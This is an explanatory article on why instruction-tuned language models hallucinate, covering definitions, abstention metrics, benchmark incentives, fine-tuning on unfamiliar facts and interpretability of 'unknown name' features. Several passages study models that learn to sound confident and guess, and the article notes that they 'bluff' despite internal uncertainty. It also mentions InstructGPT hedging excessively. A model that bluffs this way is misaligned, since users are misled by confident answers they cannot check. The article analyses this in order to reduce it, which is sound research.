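# Hallucination when a question is out of domain, vague or overly complex: how instruction-following language models respond, and what prompt wording changes

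## What counts as hallucination, and the four ways a model can respond

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on instruction-following models, which are language models trained further to do what users ask. Such a model hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. Three kinds of prompt tend to get poor responses: questions about things the model never learned reliably, questions too vague to have a single answer, and requests with more requirements than the model can satisfy at once.

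An obscure acronym can be both unfamiliar and vague. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that on 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. Few people know the acronym, and the question does not indicate whether it comes from finance, statistics or another field. All three chatbots answered incorrectly. GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. GPT-5 acknowledged that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but still guessed. None of the three said that it did not know or asked where the user had come across the term.

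### Making an instruction-following model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each word that comes next. The resulting model continues text well but is poor at following instructions. For example, when GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, was asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories.

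That example comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. It treats the chance that a contractor prefers response A to response B as

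P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The last step was reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

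The contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to that of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. But the reward is a prediction of what a contractor would like, so truth affects it only as far as the contractor can judge it and cares about it. The researchers asked the contractors to consider truthfulness, but to put helpfulness to the user first when the criteria conflicted during training. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation.

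### False facts, unsupported claims and ignored instructions

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any statement in a summary that the original document did not support, even a true one. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, people started to use the word for any fluent but false statement.

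The same sentence can be a hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has just read a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general knowledge would consider it true. Liu and colleagues would have every study state what it takes as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

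The simplest kind of hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A claim can also be unfaithful to a text that the user supplied, as when an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it beat them. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call these two types factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. The second is easier to check because it only requires comparing the output with the supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues counted only this second type when they measured hallucination on customer prompts, using tasks such as summarization where the output should add nothing to the input. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

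*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the prompt (intrinsic). It treats being wrong about the world as a separate fault. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo. The right answer is Paris, but Tokyo is consistent with the training data, so on this definition the model has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful to developers, because up-to-date documents would correct the Tokyo answer but would not necessarily stop a model from inventing things. A user can't inspect the training data, however, and sees only a confident false statement. The answer is still a hallucination under the broader definition, which covers any plausible falsehood given as fact.

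The main disagreement is over whether ignoring an instruction counts as hallucination. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which tests ways to detect hallucination in small open-weight models, adds "instruction hallucination" as a third category. It covers output in the wrong format or over the length limit, and answers that skip part of a multi-part question. Huang et al. had already put "instruction inconsistency" under faithfulness, using the example of a user who wants the question "What is the capital of France?" translated into Spanish. A model that replies "Paris" gives a true answer but doesn't translate the question. *HAD* (2025), which defines eleven fine-grained types of hallucination, also includes the wrong length or tone, but acknowledges that the cause is a failure to follow instructions and that the content contradicts nothing.

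If hallucination once meant being unfaithful to the input, there is a case for extending the term to ignored instructions, since an instruction is part of the input. Liu and colleagues reject this extension. When a model has its facts right but disregards the goal, they call it an instruction-following error and list it separately. Ouyang and colleagues also kept the two apart, giving their contractors a form with one yes-or-no box for hallucination and another for failing to follow the instruction. The narrower usage seems better. If a user asks for ten films and the model lists nine, the list contains no falsehood. The error can be found by counting, without any research, and giving the model an encyclopedia would not fix it. If the model also introduces the list as "ten films", that statement is false and the response has both faults.

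Liu and colleagues also distinguish "incentive errors", in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. The PGGB answers could well be errors of this kind. But under their formal definition, any output that contains a false claim is a hallucination, so a wrong guess qualifies whatever its cause.

### Three kinds of difficult prompt

An out-of-domain question is one whose answer the model did not learn reliably, because the fact is rare, specialist or too recent, or because it does not exist. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections of novels.

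An underspecified prompt lacks information that the user needs to supply. "How long will the drive take?" has no answer without a start and a destination, no matter how much information about roads the model has. Some underspecified prompts are also ambiguous, meaning that they have two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the American state.

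An overly complex prompt can be clear and concern only familiar things. For example, a user might ask for a week of dinners for four people on a fixed budget, with no nuts, no main ingredient repeated on consecutive days, each dinner ready in half an hour, and each recipe exactly 80 words long. Each of these requirements, or constraints, is manageable alone, but meeting them all in one response is difficult. The likely failure is a missed constraint, which is not necessarily a hallucination under the narrow definition.

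Real prompts mix these problems, as PGGB does. This matters because the remedy for one problem can be useless for another. For example, more knowledge would not help a model determine which Georgia the user meant, and asking the user to clarify is unlikely to help when the question is about a bookshop that never existed.

### Answer, assume, ask or abstain

A model can answer the question about Georgia directly ("Tbilisi"), answer with a stated assumption ("If you mean the country, Tbilisi"), or ask a clarifying question ("The country or the American state?"). It can also abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by saying "I don't know."

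For Georgia, stating an assumption looks best, since it adds only a few words and lets the user correct a wrong reading. Abstaining would be silly there, because the model can give both capitals, but abstaining is sensible for Storyhouse. The drive needs a clarifying question, because there is no reasonable assumption about where the user is going. For the dinners, a useful response similar to a stated assumption is a menu with a note that, for example, Friday's meal runs over budget.

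Studies do not always separate these four responses. Kalai and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and count a request for more context as abstaining. They call this scheme deliberately simple and note that it has no proper category for hedges, which are phrases such as "I would guess" that signal doubt. Liu and colleagues would judge the hedge "X is 70% likely to be true" but not "X is likely true", because only the first is definite enough to be wrong.

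### Coverage and selective risk

Once a model is free to abstain, a single score no longer describes it. Two numbers do better:

coverage = prompts attempted ÷ all prompts

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ prompts attempted

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The same model could instead abstain on the 40 questions where it is least sure. If it would have got 15 of those right and 25 wrong, it is left with 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

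| | Attempts everything | Abstains on the 40 least certain | Abstains on 40 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | 70 | 55 | 42 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 | 18 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 30% | 8.3% | 30% |

The model's knowledge is the same in the first two columns, but abstaining on 40 questions lowers its selective risk from 30% to 8.3%. The user also loses 15 correct answers. The last column shows the expected result if the model picks those 40 questions at random: the user loses 28 correct answers and the risk stays at 30%. Answering less therefore lowers risk only when the model is more likely to abstain on questions it would get wrong. A low selective risk also means little without the coverage beside it, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a selective risk of zero.

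Real models show the same tradeoff. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, attempted nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower.

Coverage and selective risk both depend on how a study counts clarifying questions. Suppose that 10 of the 40 abstentions in the second column were clarifying questions. A study that counts them as abstentions reports 60% coverage. A study that lets the user reply and then scores the final answer reports 70% coverage, and its selective risk could be higher or lower. Both studies' figures are correct, but they should not be compared with each other.

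### What InstructGPT got wrong

In their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues listed a few "simple mistakes" that their largest model still made. They noticed these mistakes while using the model and chose example prompts to illustrate them, so the list does not show how often they occurred. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

One of InstructGPT's mistakes was to accept a false premise, an untrue assumption built into a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer, then added that "some experts" believe eating socks helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

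Another was excessive hedging. When a user asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin would be destroyed. The researchers suspected that the training caused this. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so the contractors may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned that preference. A model can also hedge while accepting a false premise. In the sock answer, the model admits that there is no hard scientific evidence for any of the theories but never mentions that people do not eat socks.

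The list also includes worse performance when an instruction contains several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or a single constraint that is hard for language models, such as a summary in a set number of sentences. Ouyang and colleagues did not explain this failure. They thought that deliberately collecting prompts that make the model fail would greatly reduce the problems with false premises and hedging, but they did not say this about constraints.

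The list does not include vague prompts. The contractors had instructions to infer as best they could what the writer of a prompt wanted, and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. This removed the vaguest prompts from both the demonstrations and the rankings, so InstructGPT's training data probably contained few examples of a person responding to such a prompt with a question.

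## Why training and scoring favour guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain guesses like the PGGB answers in two steps. Pretraining makes a model prone to stating falsehoods, even if every text it learns from is true. Later training could remove that tendency, but most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score a guess higher on average than an admission of ignorance. Other researchers have studied a possible third cause, instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example responses. If the examples contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, it may learn to make facts up.

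### Telling true from false, and generating falsehoods

The argument that training and scoring favour guessing first appeared in September 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. The same model would rarely misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from the data.

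To make this precise, the researchers compare generating text with a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Any language model can do the simpler task, since it assigns a probability to every text: texts above some threshold count as valid, and the rest count as errors. Imagine testing a model this way on a mixture of items. Half are true texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Theorem 1 relates the model's mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it generates:

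err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each.
- err is the probability that the model generates a text from E.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies when it counts a text as valid only if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The letters stand for "is it valid".
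- δ is a calibration error. It concerns the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and equals the difference between how often the model generates one of them and how often one occurs in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because true and false texts each make up only half of the test. A false text that the model misclassifies as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but its probability under the model is above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. If the true texts that the model misclassifies as errors make up 30% of real text, they make up 15% of the test. When δ is zero, texts below the threshold also make up 30% of the model's output. There are |V| true texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so only a little of that 30% can be true and the rest is false.

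To illustrate each term, suppose that the only plausible texts are 365 claims about one person's birthday, plus "I don't know", and that real documents always give the right date. Two texts are then valid, the correct date and "I don't know", and the other 364 are false, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0% | None | 0% |
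| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | None | 0% |

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala raises the objection to his own theorem that a model could say "I don't know" every time and never hallucinate. This is not a counterexample because, as the last row shows, such a model avoids falsehoods only by being badly calibrated. It constantly produces a sentence that never appears in the example's real documents.

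Pretraining tends to remove that kind of miscalibration. Suppose a model generates its high-probability texts less often than they occur in real documents. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would fit the training data better. Training that keeps improving the fit should therefore push δ towards zero. A model can reach zero without much knowledge, as the model that gives all dates equal probability does. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this effect of pretraining, although they test a related form of calibration. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

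Theorem 1 thus applies mainly to pretrained models. Further training can make a chatbot usefully miscalibrated, so that it answers "I don't know" more often than that phrase appears in the documents it learned from.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem leads to a more concrete bound. Kalai and Vempala proved a simpler version of this bound, without prompts or the option to abstain, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In the later paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

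Facts the model has seen once set the rate of errors about facts it has never seen because they can be used to estimate how often unseen facts come up. The estimator is due to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is 200/1,000, or 20%. The intuition is that if you remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 contain nothing about that person.

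If the training data does not contain a person's birthday, the model's output cannot depend on it. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues use this to treat the true date as if someone had drawn it at random after training had finished. Any date the model gives is then wrong 364 times out of 365. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

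N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and min is the smallest such number for any question. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. The third term allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as the data grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. The figure of 20% is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

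The researchers also describe a learner that nearly meets the bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. So no proof could establish a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

Those assumptions are strong:

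- The training data contains no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, apart from "I don't know". That answer is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training examples are pairs of questions and responses, and users ask the same questions in the same proportions.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, but expect more errors when it fails. They expect the same if the data contains mistakes or if facts can be written in several ways. Dropping the assumption that facts are unrelated could instead mean fewer errors, since real facts often give clues to one another. Kalai and Vempala conceded in 2023 that a model may hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case their bounds might not apply.

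Some hallucinations also occur with facts that are not rare. Book and article references usually appear many times in the training data, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store such facts poorly, and that a database of titles would be more reliable. Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives text in chunks such as "SEE" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

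Vague questions also fall outside the theory, which defines errors using only the prompt and the response. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The answer may be entirely true, in which case it is not an error under the theory.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models miscalibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well. This reduced hallucination, as the theory predicts. They present their results as qualitative, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any exact rate.

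### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Further training could teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess, but a benchmark that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring as long as some answer has a chance of being right.

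The gain from guessing adds up over a whole test. For example, two models might both be able to answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, with a 20% chance of guessing each of the others right. A model that abstains on the other 400 scores 60% with no errors, while one that guesses is expected to score 68% with 320 wrong answers. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank the guessing model higher, but a penalty of one point per wrong answer would reverse the order.

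Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common such scoring is. The benchmarks cover science questions, mathematics, general reasoning, programming and instruction following. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software engineering problems, counts both a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty as failures. IFEval tests requests with several constraints, such as a summary of over 300 words without commas, and has no specific option for abstaining.

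The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models also grade several other benchmarks, where they sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

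The survey covered only ten benchmarks, which the researchers chose for their influence. Some other tests do credit abstention. BBQ, a test for social bias, contains many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. The survey found that such tests are rare among those that attract the most attention.

The full SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the effect on real scores. The table adds coverage and selective risk, calculated from the published percentages.

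| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Coverage | 97.4% | 36.8% |
| Selective risk | 79% | 57% |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the first version of the paper, gives slightly different figures but shows the same pattern. In the post, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of questions and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. Its lower score in the original comparison was therefore not due to knowing less.

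However, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini did give were wrong, so it would have done better to abstain on many more questions.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on four larger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With Grok 4, wrong answers fell from about 47% of questions to 15%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject this method for all four.

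### Whether benchmark scores shape models

None of this proves that benchmarks make models hallucinate. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark usually measures a model after training, and its score has an effect only if someone acts on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimize for scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, but the paper has no experiment showing that changing a leaderboard changes how developers train their models.

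The evidence that scoring changes behaviour is better when the score is itself the training reward. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, on trivia and multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version of the experiment and scored 0 in the other.

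A random guess among four options is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining if abstaining loses 3 points, but worse if it loses none. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with a penalty for abstaining made more random guesses, while the model trained without one abstained more often. Both still tended to answer familiar questions correctly.

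How far this applies to commercial chatbots depends on what their developers reward. InstructGPT was rewarded for matching contractors' preferences rather than for benchmark accuracy, and it still invented experts who recommend eating socks, so benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy, and hallucination rates in general have fallen while right-or-wrong scoring remained the norm.

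OpenAI argues that a good hallucination benchmark would not solve the problem, because such benchmarks already exist and have little effect against hundreds of others that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that web search and larger models will not solve it either, because some questions have no available answer, and right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

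### Training on facts the model lacks

Instruction tuning could encourage models to invent details even if no benchmark existed. For example, a training response might be a detailed biography of an obscure chemist about whom the model learned nothing in pretraining. Because the model cannot recall the details, it may learn to produce such details whether or not it knows them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and labelled the fact unknown if all 170 were wrong. They then trained the model on sets of questions and answers of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They measured hallucination by accuracy on other questions,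 so every wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was greater when they made up a larger share of the data. When a model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts that the original model had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

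Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percentage points. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar but weaker relationship held for kinds of questions that were absent from the training set. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are located could make answers about who founded a company less accurate.

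Kang and colleagues studied how a model answers unfamiliar questions. They hypothesized that a model cannot learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training example, so it learns a "blind guess" that fits such examples on average. In one experiment, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice training examples and C for the other half. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each.

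The same method can teach abstention. When the researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia examples to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar questions. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

More recent tests have reproduced the harm from training on new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have caused the drop. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), controlled studies have also found the effect in long-form writing and for individual claims in instruction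 data.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to control exactly what each model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. In one experiment, the researchers made every fact of one type new to the model, such as all the fields of study, while the other three types stayed familiar. Accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell by more than half. It fell less on other types and on questions about the real world.

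The overall share of new facts predicted the harm poorly. A small share did little damage if the data still contained familiar facts of the same type, but severe damage if the researchers removed those familiar facts. A company that fine-tunes a model on an entirely new subject could therefore run a risk even if the new material is a small part of the training set. Most of these experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the researchers also ran the key ones on models with up to 32 billion.

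Researchers disagree about why this happens. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* attributes the problem to forgetting, with new facts disrupting old ones. Dang and colleagues found that models which had learned new facts paid less attention to the name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. Most of these tests measure lost accuracy on facts the model used to know, and forgetting explains that loss at least as well as a habit of giving unsupported answers does. Kang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for a habit, because they show models copying the kind of response they had learned to give to unfamiliar questions.

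Some of the same remedies apply whichever explanation is right. Developers can stop training early, leave out facts the model has not already learned, or, near the end of training, add some facts it has already learned. The last of these restored attention to the name in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by keeping its instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

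Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers in unknown examples with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model had begun to abstain on some questions it could have answered.

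### Whether abstaining makes hallucination avoidable

Hallucination is not inevitable, according to Kalai and colleagues, though many writers have argued that it is. A 2024 *Scientific American* article by Lauren Leffer, for example, was headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Kalai and colleagues give the simple counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala thinks later training could in principle reduce a language model's hallucination rate to zero.

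The counterexample refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, but few people would want to use such a program as a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce much that is valid. How many correct answers a model has to give up to avoid errors depends on how well it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

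OpenAI argues that recognizing likely errors can be easier than producing correct answers, and that a small model may even have an advantage in doing so. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can respond that it can't answer a question in that language, but a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

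## How a model registers that it does not know

A model can recognize that it is likely to be wrong only if something in its computation differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers have found such differences in several models by examining the computation before the first word of a reply. It is less certain that models use these differences when they decline to answer.

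A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers look in these numbers for features, which are patterns that become active when the text involves a particular thing, such as Texas or a person's first name. An active feature can strengthen or suppress features in later layers. To test what a feature does, researchers change its activity and check whether the reply changes, a technique called steering.

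### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) approximated the model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its original components. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to the next token and how strongly. They then checked the resulting diagram by altering the original model's internal activations.

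One of their prompts asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model does not recognize. When they gave Claude the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The tracing suggests that the chat reply came about as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. These are features that are active when the assistant questions a premise or reports that it lacks information. They seem to be on by default, whatever the user asks.
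2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sport push the model to name one, but the "can't answer" features have a larger effect, and the reply begins with "I apologize".

The second step differs when the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Nothing then outweighs the push to name a sport, so Claude answers "Basketball".

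This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude replied that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, while none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to weaken the default, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written.

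Steering mostly gave the results this explanation predicts:

| Person in the question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
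| Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

The third result does not fit this pattern. If unfamiliar names cause Claude to decline, strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made it decline to answer about Jordan, but it did not. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their original activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

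Their method also gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter. The study is good evidence that this process occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku for some questions about people. It does not show how often the process explains a hallucination, or whether newer Claude models work the same way.

### Known and unknown names in other models

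A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost exclusively for one group.

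The best features separated familiar from unfamiliar names across all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, while an "unknown" feature was active for "20 Angry Men", which does not exist, and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The separation was clearest in the middle layers, so the model distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names well before it produces an answer.

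Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, but the features also affected whether the chat version declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 test questions about unfamiliar names. When they altered the model so it could not produce this feature, it declined far less often than before. Pretraining therefore seems to teach a model which names are familiar, and later training may connect unfamiliarity to declining. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

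The "unknown" feature may also interfere with recall. When a model answers a question about a film, some of its components move information from the film's title to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. In Gemma, these components drew less on unfamiliar titles than on familiar ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less on familiar titles too.

However, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model at a strength about twice the size of the hidden state, much more than the feature contributes when the model reads ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with realistic values. They took the feature's value from a question about an unfamiliar name and copied it into a matched question about a familiar one. If the model normally relied on this feature to decline, copying the value should have made it decline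 the second question much more often, but the increase was very small. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate pattern linked to refusing instructions, so the method can detect effects where they exist.

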